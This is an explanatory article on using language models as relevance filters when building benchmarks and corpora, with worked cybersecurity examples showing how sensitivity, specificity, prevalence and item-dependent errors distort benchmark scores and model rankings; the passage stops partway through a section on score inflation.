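# Filtering datasets with a language model as relevance judge, and how reliable its verdicts and confidence scores are

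## What an LLM filter does and how its errors are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. An LLM filter uses such a model to judge which items belong in a dataset. Researchers use these filters to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for measuring what AI models can do, and corpora, which are collections of text for training them. The researcher writes an instruction, or prompt, that names a subject, then shows the model one candidate item at a time and keeps or discards it according to the reply. The filter splits the full set of candidates, called the item pool, into a kept set and a rejected set.

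An LLM filter is cheap and fast, but it sometimes keeps items that don't belong and discards items that do. Either mistake changes what the finished dataset measures. Researchers estimate how often these mistakes happen by comparing the filter's verdicts with human judgments of the same items, called reference labels.

### One question on its way through a filter

Suppose a team wants to test what AI models know about cybersecurity. There is little ready-made material. The computer security part of the well-known MMLU exam has only 100 questions, according to Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. The team therefore turns to a larger general pool, MMLU-Pro. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) lists that test's 12,032 multiple-choice questions under 14 headings, among them computer science (410), engineering (969) and law (1,101).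 None of the headings is cybersecurity, and security questions could fall under several of them, so a person or a model has to go through the pool question by question.

In an invented item from the law section, a hospital left patient records on an unprotected server, and the candidate must say what the hospital now owes its patients. Is this a cybersecurity question?

That depends on how the team defines the domain. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) used two definitions to build *Primus*, a collection of security training data from the company Trend Micro. To pick out relevant Wikipedia categories, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of topics that included data protection, cryptography and cybercrime. To label documents, they gave it only the name of the domain and two worked examples, one of them a passage about tall fences and barbed wire that falls outside the domain. The hospital question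 easily fits the topic list, but the shorter definition leaves the model to decide where the domain ends.

The prompt consists of the definition, the examples, the required reply format and the text of the item. Yu and colleagues asked for a reason of at most 100 characters, followed by a bracketed label, either "Cybersecurity" or "Other". A short program then searches the reply for the label, a step called parsing. In early 2023, replies could be harder to parse. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 returned only the requested labels, while the search chatbot YouChat answered in whole sentences, though all but two of its answers opened with a plain statement of relevance. Newer models rarely break the format. When Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade benchmark answers in 2026, at least 99.99% of its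 486,620 replies followed the required format.

Generation settings can still make a reply unusable. The same audit describes a benchmark that stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, returned nothing, and its score rose by 85.9 percentage points once the auditors fixed the settings. An LLM filter with the same fault would get an empty reply for every item, and it would reject the whole pool if it counted unreadable replies as "no".

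If a filter outputs a grade or a probability instead of a plain yes or no, it needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can greatly change how many items pass. Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade 10,828 pairs of question and passage on a four-step scale. The usual convention for that collection counts the top two grades as relevant, so 2,695 pairs pass. If the threshold were one grade lower, 5,143 would pass.

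The team can run the model on every item in a pool of 12,032 questions. Web corpora contain billions of pages, so researchers usually have the LLM judge a sample and use a small classifier for the rest. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to label documents as related or unrelated to cybersecurity and trained a small model on 26,000 of them. The training data therefore included Gemini's mistakes. Yu and colleagues instead used the LLM to set the classifier's threshold. Their classifier scored web pages from 0 to 1, and they had GPT-4o judge 50 texts from each band of scores. Fewer than half the texts scoring below 0.003 concerned cybersecurity, so they set the threshold there. This kept 15.3 billion tokens (word fragments), while a threshold of 0.9 would have kept 1.2 billion.

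### What the model can return

The output of an LLM filter takes one of four forms, and some filters combine them.

- A **yes or no** says only whether the item belongs.
- A **graded score** says how closely the item fits. On the 0-to-3 scale common in search research, which Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, set out, 0 means that a passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 that it seems related without answering it, 2 that it holds an answer that is unclear or buried, and 3 that it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.
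- A **stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model writes to say how sure it is. Berriche and colleagues had their question classifiers add "low", "medium" or "high" to each label.
- A **yes-token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its next word, which the researcher reads from the model's output distribution without asking for it in the prompt.

The provider often determines which of these outputs a team can get. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) obtained class probabilities from open-source models but only a YES or NO from closed ones.

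A relevance grade is separate from the model's confidence in its verdict. A model can be certain that the hospital question is only loosely about security, which calls for a low grade and a high confidence. Only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, does a confidence of 0.9 mean that nine verdicts in ten are right.

### Relevance, soundness and difficulty

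An item can belong to the domain and still be a bad or trivially easy question. Many pipelines check domain, quality and difficulty at once, which makes the checks hard to separate.

A sound question has exactly one correct answer, and the answer key gives it. For *SECURE*, a cybersecurity benchmark, graduate students in computer security read through the machine-generated questions. As *SECURE* (2024) reports, the team removed 2.9%, 3.5% and 6.9% of three question sets because the questions had no answer in the given context or more than one. All of those questions could have been perfectly on topic. Answer keys go wrong too: among 998 questions that Berriche and colleagues checked because most models disagreed with the key, an automated search of authoritative sources found 238 keys to be wrong. (They picked those questions for their suspicious look, so the figure is no estimate for benchmarks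 at large.)

Some teams combine relevance and soundness in one verdict. In *RedSage*, a project that built both a security model and a benchmark, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) had a model check each generated question for format, correctness, plausible wrong options, topical relevance and consistency, and return a single pass or fail. A fail alone does not show whether the question was off topic or had some other flaw. When Kassianik and colleagues tested their filters, they had a frontier model label 1,000 random documents separately for text quality and relevance.

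Keeping them apart matters because general measures of quality can undervalue text from a specialised domain. In that test, the quality filters threw out pages from two of the field's central references, the CVE list of known vulnerabilities and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, so the team dropped most of its rule-based filters. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the team lowered an educational-quality classifier's default cut-off from 2.5 to 2.2 out of 5 because cybersecurity writing tends to score a little lower than general educational text.

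A language model can also judge how difficult a question is. *SecBench* (2024) gives a prompt for GPT-4 that assigns each question a security subfield and, in the same reply, marks it as testing either memory or reasoning. *CyberCertBench* (2026) uses a separate prompt that sorts questions into three classes from easiest to hardest. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, instead had models from many leading laboratories attempt every question, to make sure that the final set was hard enough. This procedure doesn't judge relevance, since a question that every model gets right may still be about cybersecurity.

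### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each verdict has one of four outcomes when compared with a reference label. A true positive is a relevant item the filter keeps, and a false positive is an irrelevant item it keeps. A false negative is a relevant item it rejects, and a true negative is an irrelevant item it rejects. The counts below come from the 10,828 pairs that GPT-3.5 judged for Faggioli and colleagues in February 2023. The model is long out of date, but the arithmetic is the same for any filter.

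| | Assessors: relevant | Assessors: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: relevant | 1,433 (true positives) | 1,262 (false positives) | 2,695 |
| GPT-3.5: not relevant | 1,994 (false negatives) | 6,139 (true negatives) | 8,133 |
| Total | 3,427 | 7,401 | 10,828 |

**Prevalence** is the share of the pool that is relevant (3,427 of 10,828, or 32%). **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of relevant items that the filter keeps (1,433 of 3,427, or 42%). **Specificity** is the share of irrelevant items that it rejects (6,139 of 7,401, or 83%). **Precision** is the share of kept items that are relevant (1,433 of 2,695, or 53%). Used as a filter, GPT-3.5 would have lost more than half of the relevant items, and nearly half of what it kept would have been irrelevant.

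Sensitivity and precision are easy to mix up because both divide the same 1,433 items, but by different totals. Sensitivity is the share of relevant items in the pool that the filter kept, while precision is the share of items in the finished dataset that are relevant. Many papers report only F1, the harmonic mean of the two, so a reader cannot tell which of them was low.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 7,572 of 10,828, or 69.9%. A rule that rejected every pair unread would score almost as high, 68.4%, because 7,401 of the pairs are irrelevant.

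Accuracy becomes less informative as relevant items become rarer. If 120 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions concerned security (an invented figure), rejecting every question would give 99.0% accuracy and an empty benchmark. The small classifier that Suryanto and colleagues trained to find cybersecurity pages reached 97.3% accuracy on its validation set, with 93.8% precision and 90.2% sensitivity. On the open web it kept only about 0.5% of documents, so a rule that discarded every page would have agreed with it 99.5% of the time. Rarity also lowers precision, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

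Cohen's kappa deals with part of the problem. It measures how far two judges agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each judge kept the same rate of "relevant" verdicts but assigned them at random. In the table p_o is 0.699. GPT-3.5 called 24.9% of the pairs relevant and the assessors 31.6%, so by chance they would both say "relevant" on about 8% of pairs and "not relevant" on about 51%. That makes p_e 0.592 and kappa 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is also the score of the rule that rejects everything.

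High raw agreement and a middling kappa often occur together. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, two human annotators agreed on 94% of a 50-question sample, yet their kappa was 0.68. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement.

Kappa does not show whether a filter admits too much or rejects too much. Swapping the 1,262 false positives in the table with the 1,994 false negatives would leave kappa at 0.26, but the filter would then admit too much instead of rejecting too much. Saha and colleagues found some models too ready to call a document relevant, and larger, more modern ones too strict. The difference matters when building a dataset because a person can later remove irrelevant documents from the kept set but will seldom go back through the rejected one. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately shows how often the filter makes each kind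 of error.

### Where the practice came from

These methods of judging and counting are much older than language models. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested search engines by the Cranfield method, which needs a collection of documents, a set of queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. The judgments are the expensive part. Faggioli and colleagues cite TREC-8, a round of the Text REtrieval Conference, where judging more than 86,000 documents for 50 topics took over 700 hours and cost about 15,000 US dollars. From around 2010, researchers also paid crowd workers to judge documents, which cost less but produced more errors.

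Medicine and other fields that write systematic literature reviews use a similar routine. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* recommends that at least two people read every title and abstract and decide whether the study qualifies, without seeing each other's ratings. Reviewers began using software for this work before they used prompted models, with mixed results. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, a screening program working alone marked 2% of abstracts for inclusion, while the reference review had included 10%.

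Prompted models came into use as relevance judges in early 2023. Faggioli and colleagues ran their experiments in January and February of that year, when each GPT-3.5 judgment cost them about one US cent, compared with 25 cents for a human judgment in a task of similar scope. By 2024, such models were filtering passages in search evaluation. In one condition of *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o removed some of the passages before human assessors judged the rest, which cut the average pool for each topic by 38%. Builders of domain benchmarks and corpora adopted the same technique, but had the model judge relevance to a subject such as cybersecurity instead of a search query.

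### Reference labels are judgments too

All the measures above treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree about relevance. Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, takes it as known that individual assessments vary widely. Faggioli and colleagues compare their kappa of 0.26 with the 0.52 found earlier between two kinds of human judgment, and 0.52 is a fairer ceiling for a filter's kappa than 1. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) treats one expert's grades as subjective and another's as equally plausible, and reports new judgments of a 2019 search collection by two annotators per topic.

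Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) note in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* that researchers usually test automated screening against human reviewers, who themselves wrongly include some studies and exclude others. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collected three benchmarking studies of human reviewers, from students to experienced staff, and found sensitivities between 47% and 90% and specificities between 73% and 100%.

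Some apparent filter errors therefore reflect human disagreement. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an AI screening tool differed from the human decision on 29 of 160 abstracts. The human reviewers had disagreed among themselves on 22 of the 160, and for those, another researcher's decision counted as correct. Six of the tool's 29 errors were on those 22 abstracts. Imperfect labels can also make a filter look more accurate than it is, when the model and the human make the same mistake. Faggioli and colleagues point out that with human judgments as the gold standard, nobody can detect when a model becomes the better judge.

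If a reviewer missed the word "server" in the hospital question, a second reading will fix the label. But if two security experts read the question carefully and still disagree because the domain definition doesn't specify whether data protection counts, the team has to decide that before it can score any filter on the question.

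## How filtering errors change a benchmark score

Even after a team defines what counts as cybersecurity, its filter will admit some questions that don't belong and reject some that do. A benchmark score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so either mistake can raise or lower the score, even for a model that played no part in the filtering. The size of the change depends on the filter's error rates, how rare relevant questions are in the pool, and which questions the filter misjudges.

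### How much of the kept set is relevant

Let s be the filter's sensitivity, c its specificity and p the prevalence of relevant items. In a pool of N items, pN are relevant and the filter keeps spN of them. The other (1 − p)N are irrelevant, and the filter wrongly keeps (1 − c)(1 − p)N. Precision is the relevant part of the kept set divided by the whole of it, and N cancels:

precision = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

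In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 questions, 500 concern cybersecurity (p = 0.05). A filter with sensitivity s = 0.90 and specificity c = 0.95 keeps 450 of these, along with 5% of the 9,500 irrelevant questions, or 475. Its precision is 450/925, or 48.6%, so more than half of the resulting "cybersecurity" benchmark is about something else.

The filter is right about nine relevant questions in ten and nineteen irrelevant ones in twenty, but irrelevant questions outnumber relevant ones 19 to 1. The formula is easier to read as odds:

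relevant : irrelevant in the kept set = (p / (1 − p)) × (s / (1 − c))

Before filtering, the odds that an item is relevant are 1 to 19. The filter multiplies these odds by its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the odds for an item it keeps are 18 to 19, a precision of 48.6%. When relevant items are rare, better specificity raises precision far more than better sensitivity does. Here, perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 51.3%, while a specificity of 0.99 would raise it to 82.6%.

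Precision depends on both the filter's multiplier of 18 and the starting odds, which vary by pool. The same filter would reach a precision of 94.7% in a pool where half the questions were relevant, and 15.4% where 1% were. A team therefore can't assume that precision measured on one pool will hold for another.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect on a dataset where they could check every item. Their detector, a simple rule that used no language model, flagged large moves in US stock-index futures as responses to official economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates and compared the results with official calendars. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, every detection was real. On first Fridays of the month, when the US usually publishes its jobs figures, 9.0% of detections were false. On business days 6 to 16 of each month,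 only about a tenth of which had an inflation release, 81.7% were false.

Averaging the precision from the first two pools would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third. The formula predicted 17.7%, and the true figure was 18.3%. Precision was this low because a scaling mistake in the code made the detector flag about 36% of ordinary dates. The Federal Reserve's calendar could not expose the mistake because it contained no ordinary dates. For the same reason, a team that tests its prompt on a few dozen obvious cybersecurity questions learns almost nothing about specificity.

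Very rare categories need a labeler with extremely high specificity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing company Pinterest uses LLM labels to estimate what share of users' views goes to content that breaks its rules. In their example, that share is 0.1% and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. In a million views, 1,000 are of violating content, and a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.90 catches 900 of them. It also flags 999 acceptable ones, so about half the detections are false and the measured share is 90% too high.

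These figures are calculations, because Pinterest keeps its real levels confidential. The company does act on the result by tuning its prompts to minimise false positives as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well LLMs check citations in research papers, where bad citations are rare. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of those GPT-5.1 flags are bad. By the odds formula, GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as it was to flag a good one. A more cautious model caught fewer bad citations but had higher precision, because it raised far fewer false alarms.

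The size of the kept set doesn't reveal these errors either. Dobi and colleagues point out that at one prevalence the two kinds of error cancel out in the total. For the filter in the example, this happens when a third of the pool is relevant. Out of 10,000 questions it would keep 3,333, the same as the number of relevant ones, but a tenth of those it kept would be irrelevant.

### Wrongly admitted questions

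The score on the kept set is a weighted average of two scores:

score on kept set = precision × score on kept relevant items + (1 − precision) × score on kept irrelevant items

Suppose the team uses its 925 questions to compare two models. Of the 500 relevant questions, 300 are easy and 200 are hard. Model A correctly answers 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and model B answers 70% and 50%. A gets 240 + 60 = 300 right, a true domain score of 60.0%, and B gets 210 + 100 = 310 right, or 62.0%, so B is the better model on cybersecurity. On the irrelevant questions (which might be general computing or law), A gets 80% right and B gets 70%.

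If the filter loses its 50 relevant questions at random, A and B still score 60.0% and 62.0% on the remaining 450. The 475 wrongly admitted questions alone then raise A to 70.3% and B to 66.1%. A now leads by about four points, although B is better at the subject the benchmark is meant to test.

Contamination can also lower scores. If the irrelevant questions had been harder than the relevant ones, both models' scores would have dropped. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) shows how far a score can fall in a medical setting, where the LLM's labels serve as the answer key for a diagnostic model. If 10% of patients are ill and the LLM labels 10% of healthy patients as ill, a diagnostic model that makes no mistakes appears to find only about 53% of the cases. Out of 10,000 patients, 1,000 are ill and the LLM wrongly adds 900, so the perfect model finds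 1,000 of 1,900, and its apparent sensitivity equals the precision of the LLM's labels.

Contamination can either dilute or inflate a result, depending on the statistic. A contaminated estimate is therefore not always a cautious one, though researchers sometimes argue that it is. Huang and colleagues found both effects in the same price data. False detections shrank the average price response but inflated the same response divided by the typical size of the move, because they also lowered the divisor. Filtering errors can likewise lower the divisor of a benchmark score that a team reports as a share of the best model's score or of a human baseline on the same questions.

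The example also assumes that the wrongly admitted questions are typical of the irrelevant ones, which is unlikely. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), passages that LLMs wrongly judged relevant to a search query contained more of the query's words than passages they correctly rejected. A cybersecurity filter that errs in the same way would admit questions that mention passwords or servers, even if they aren't about security. Precision is enough to calculate the share of irrelevant questions in the filtered benchmark, but a team has to look at the questions the filter let in to find out whether the irrelevant ones raise or lower the score.

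### Wrongly rejected questions

Dropping relevant questions at random does not bias a benchmark score. If the filter drops 50 of the 500 this way, the other 450 give the same score on average, with slightly more noise. The score becomes biased when the filter is more likely to drop the questions a model gets wrong, or the ones it gets right.

An identity from survey statistics gives the exact size of this bias. For each relevant question, let "kept" be 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 if not, and let "correct" be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The score on the kept questions is the share that are both kept and correct, divided by the share kept. Subtracting the true score gives

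score on kept − true score = P(kept and correct) / P(kept) − P(correct)

= [P(kept and correct) − P(kept) × P(correct)] / P(kept)

= Cov(kept, correct) / P(kept)

The covariance is positive when the filter tends to keep questions that the model gets right. If the filter's choices are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, the covariance and the bias are both zero. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses this identity to study surveys that people choose whether to answer, and traces it to work from 1954. The identity assumes nothing about how the sample was selected, and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates that it holds for both random and non-random samples. It does require correct grading, so a wrong answer key is a separate problem.

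If the filter in the example instead keeps 98% of the easy relevant questions and 78% of the hard ones, it keeps 294 + 156 = 450 of the 500, so its overall sensitivity is still 0.90. Model A answers 80% of the 294 and 30% of the 156 correctly, or 282 in total. The share of relevant questions that are both kept and answered correctly is 282/500 = 0.564, and 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.540, so the covariance is 0.024. Dividing by 0.90 gives a bias of 2.7 points, which raises A's score from 60.0% to 62.7%.

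Model B depends less on the easy questions. Its covariance is 0.0096 and its bias is 1.1 points, which raises its score from 62.0% to 63.1%. The same filter, with the same sensitivity, raises A's score more than B's and shrinks B's lead on the relevant questions from 2.0 points to 0.4.

The gap between 98% and 78% is invented, but a real filter could plausibly reject hard questions more often. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* also found that the relevant passages LLMs missed contained fewer of the query's words than those they recognised. If the hard questions in a pool describe a security problem without naming it, as the hospital question does, a filter that relies on vocabulary will reject more of them. If the hard questions are instead full of technical terms, the filter could reject more of the easy ones, and the bias would reverse.

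Meng writes the bias as a product of three factors: the correlation between being kept and the quantity measured, the square root of (1 − f)/f (where f is the share kept), and the standard deviation of that quantity. The second factor makes strict filters riskier. It is 1/3 when a filter keeps 90% of the relevant items and 1 when it keeps half, so the same correlation produces three times the bias. For model A, a correlation of 0.16 would produce a bias of about 2.7 points if the filter kept 90% and about 8 points if it kept half.

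A larger pool doesn't reduce the bias from filtering errors. On 500 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence. With 50,000 questions the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, but the bias doesn't change, so the team becomes confident in a wrong score. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded. Even with a correlation that small, 2.3 million responses would be worth no more than a random sample of about 400.

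### When the ranking survives

The table puts both errors together. The counts are averages, which is why some of them are fractions.

| | Questions | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy relevant, whole pool | 300 | 240 | 210 |
| Hard relevant, whole pool | 200 | 60 | 100 |
| All relevant (true score) | 500 | 300 (60.0%) | 310 (62.0%) |
| Easy relevant, kept | 294 | 235.2 | 205.8 |
| Hard relevant, kept | 156 | 46.8 | 78.0 |
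| All relevant, kept | 450 | 282.0 (62.7%) | 283.8 (63.1%) |
| Irrelevant, kept | 475 | 380.0 (80.0%) | 332.5 (70.0%) |
| Whole kept set | 925 | 662.0 (71.6%) | 616.3 (66.6%) |

B's true score is 2.0 points higher than A's, but its benchmark score is 4.9 points lower. The ranking reversed because the filter inflated A's score by 11.6 points and B's by only 4.6. Inflating both scores by 11.6 points would not have changed the ranking.

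The same reasoning gives the general condition. Write "gap" for B's score minus A's, and let d be 1 for a question that only B answers correctly, −1 for one that only A answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. Then

gap on kept set = precision × [true gap + Cov(kept, d) / P(kept)] + (1 − precision) × gap on kept irrelevant items

Filtering errors do not change which of two models ranks higher if the measured gap between them has the same sign as the true gap. This is certain if, among relevant questions, the filter's rejections are unrelated to which model does better, and if the models tie or stand in their true order on the wrongly admitted questions. Neither condition holds in the example, where the covariance term takes 1.6 points off B's lead and the irrelevant questions favour A by 10 points.

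A few irrelevant questions can reverse a close ranking. B leads by 1.8 correct answers on the 450 relevant questions kept, and each irrelevant question reduces that lead by a tenth of an answer on average, so 18 produce a tie and 19 put A ahead. The filter would need a specificity above 99.8% to admit fewer than 18 of the 9,500 irrelevant questions. Even in the pool where half the questions are relevant, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, A would lead 63.6% to 63.4%.

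Dorner and Hardt (2024, *Don't Label Twice*) prove a related condition for benchmarks with wrong answer labels. They compare two classifiers that each sort items into two classes. If all errors are independent and each label is right with probability q, a true accuracy gap of ε shrinks to (2q − 1)ε on average. Labels that are 90% accurate would, on average, cut a 2-point lead to 1.6 points without reversing it.

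Label errors that depend on the item are more dangerous. The better of two classifiers is then sure to have the higher expected score if the labels are at least as accurate on items that only it gets right as on items that only the other gets right. Otherwise, the worse classifier can have the higher expected score, and a larger test set then makes it more likely to score higher.

A filter selects questions without changing their labels, but the same argument applies, because only questions on which the two models differ can affect the gap. If each model's answers are independent within the easy and the hard group, B alone gets 112 of the relevant questions right and A alone gets 102. The filter keeps 92% of the questions only A gets right but 86% of those only B gets right, which reduces B's lead from 10 answers to 1.8.

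### Why high accuracy is not enough

The example filter has an accuracy of 94.75%, slightly below the 95% that rejecting every question would achieve. If the team raises its specificity to 0.99, the filter admits only 95 irrelevant questions and its accuracy rises to 98.55%, but A still wrongly leads, by 65.7% to 64.3%. A filter that admits no irrelevant questions and randomly discards half of the relevant ones has a lower accuracy, 97.5%, yet it leaves the expected scores at 60.0% and 62.0%, in the right order.

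Accuracy counts errors without regard to where they fall. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, illustrate this with a simulated drug study in which an AI annotator reads 10,000 patient records and marks the ones that mention a side effect. The drug's true effect, a regression coefficient, was 1.0. An annotator that was 85% accurate and made its mistakes at random produced an estimate of 0.62. One that was 93.6% accurate but mostly missed side effects in patients on the drug produced 0.37, and one that was 93.8% accurate but mostly missed them in the comparison group produced 1.43. The two more accurate annotators gave worse estimates, one too low and the other too high.

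Their reanalysis of a real trial gave a similar result. Eight LLMs scored pupils' essays from a reading programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 using human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the LLMs' scores. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, but Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the human estimate of the effect.

Search researchers had already encountered this problem with human judges. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that averages held up when some assessors made systematic mistakes, but the ranking of search systems could change a great deal. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), describing that work, adds that rankings can shift even when agreement on individual labels stays high. This weakens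 the usual argument for an LLM filter, that it agrees with human judges on most items.

Errors can also depend on the system under test. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) cites evidence that LLM judges favour search systems that rank results with an LLM. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions. He measured how well it graded them by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), where 0 is no better than chance. J was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen2.5 7B and only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B. In his case study, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could produce an apparently confident result that ranked the better model below the worse one.

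A dataset filter is less likely than such a judge to favour one model, because it sees only the questions and makes each decision once for all models. It can still do so indirectly. A filter built on a close relative of model A might reject the security questions that both of them misread, so A would no longer be tested on some questions it would get wrong. A single error rate for the whole pool would not reveal this. Dobi and colleagues warn that even separate figures for sensitivity and specificity mislead when some items are systematically harder to label and the validation set contains too few of them. They therefore draw the items for human checking by the same random procedure as the rest of their data, which also matters for correcting a filter's errors.

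## How often the yes-or-no verdict agrees with human judges

The example filter in the previous section kept 90% of the relevant questions and rejected 95% of the rest, but those rates were hypothetical. Researchers have measured real rates mainly in search evaluation, where a model decides whether a passage answers a query, and in literature screening, where it decides whether a study belongs in a systematic review. Screening is more like building a domain benchmark, because one written definition applies to the whole pool of records and few of them qualify.

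### How a model grades a search result

Search researchers compare the grades that a human assessor and a model separately give to query-document pairs. Each pair consists of a query and a text that a search engine returned for it.

UMBRELA is a widely used prompt for this task. It is an open-source reproduction of a method that Microsoft developed for Bing, and Farzi and Dietz (2025) reprint it in full in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*. The prompt starts with the 0-to-3 scale described earlier and adds guidance on borderline cases. A passage gets 1 if it is only somewhat related to the topic, 2 if it contains something important along with extra material, and 3 only if it keeps entirely to the topic. The model is then told to consider the intent behind the search, rate how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, combine the two ratings into a whole-number score,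 and return that score without any reasoning.

Neither the grade definitions nor the human assessors' scale includes trustworthiness. A model that follows the steps could therefore mark down a passage that answers the query but looks unreliable, and this would count as a mistake about relevance in the comparison.

For a yes-or-no verdict, grades 2 and 3 again count as relevant. Parsing can also affect the verdict. Farzi and Dietz's program recorded a 0 for any reply without a score in an expected format. LLaMA-3-8B gave such replies in 1.6% to 1.9% of cases, while the two larger models they ran gave none.

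### Single verdicts and whole rankings

Farzi and Dietz gave the UMBRELA prompt to four models and took the figures for GPT-4o from the paper that introduced the prompt. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the results for a 2023 collection of 4,423 pairs that human assessors graded. Researchers use this collection to compare 35 search systems.

| Model | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, yes or no | Kendall's tau |
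|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Kappa measures agreement on individual grades, while Kendall's tau measures agreement on how search systems rank. Researchers score and rank the systems once with the human grades and once with the model's. Tau is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so identical rankings have a tau of 1. The 35 systems form 595 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means that GPT-4o's grades reversed the order of about 26 of them.

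The rankings therefore agree closely, but the individual verdicts do not. On this collection, none of the models reaches the kappa of 0.52 that Faggioli and colleagues cite for two kinds of human judgment. FLAN-T5-large barely beats chance on the four grades but still produces a similar ranking. It failed to do so on a 2020 collection, where its tau was only 0.72.

A 2024 contest called LLMJudge used the same 4,423 pairs, and Rahmani and colleagues published the 42 sets of labels that eight teams produced for it. On the four grades, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, while tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The labels with the highest kappa, from GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt, had a tau of 0.90. The highest tau, 0.95, came from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, whose kappa was only 0.18, so the labels that agreed best with human judges on single pairs did not agree best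 on the ranking.

A judge can rank systems correctly even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because rankings depend on averages, and errors common to all systems largely cancel out. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of relevant passages but also 40% of irrelevant ones. In a pool where 30% of passages are relevant, its kappa would be 0.40. If system X returns six relevant passages in every ten and system Y returns four, the judge will on average count seven for X (5.4 + 1.6) and six for Y (3.6 + 2.4). It overcounts for both systems and halves the gap between them, but still ranks X first. With enough queries, this order holds as long as the judge is more likely to accept a relevant passage than an irrelevant one and treats both systems alike.

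If the judge's error rate differs between systems, their order can change. Suppose Y's irrelevant results are near misses and the judge accepts 70% of them. Y's count rises to 7.8, and Y overtakes X. The order is also more likely to change when the systems are close in quality. Saha and colleagues cite an experiment in which tau fell to about 0.51 when researchers ranked only the 20 best systems, so the two rankings disagreed about one pair of systems in four.

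Averaging does not help a dataset filter in this way, because each verdict determines whether one item is kept. The relevant figures are therefore kappa on single pairs and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Farzi and Dietz reach a similar conclusion about using model grades as training data, and recommend only the larger models for this.

Agreement also depends on which grades the researcher counts as relevant. In the LLMJudge contest, the best kappa was 0.43 with the usual cutoff, which counts grades 2 and 3, and 0.42 when grade 1 counted too. It fell to 0.32 when only grade 3 counted, and three entries scored exactly 0 at that cutoff, as a model would if it never gave the top grade. A team that wants only questions squarely about cybersecurity would be using this strictest cutoff, where agreement was lowest.

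### Whether models accept too much

Many search studies find that models give higher grades than people do. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* with four small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt on collections from 2019 and 2020. In yes-or-no verdicts, every model wrongly accepted more pairs than it wrongly rejected.

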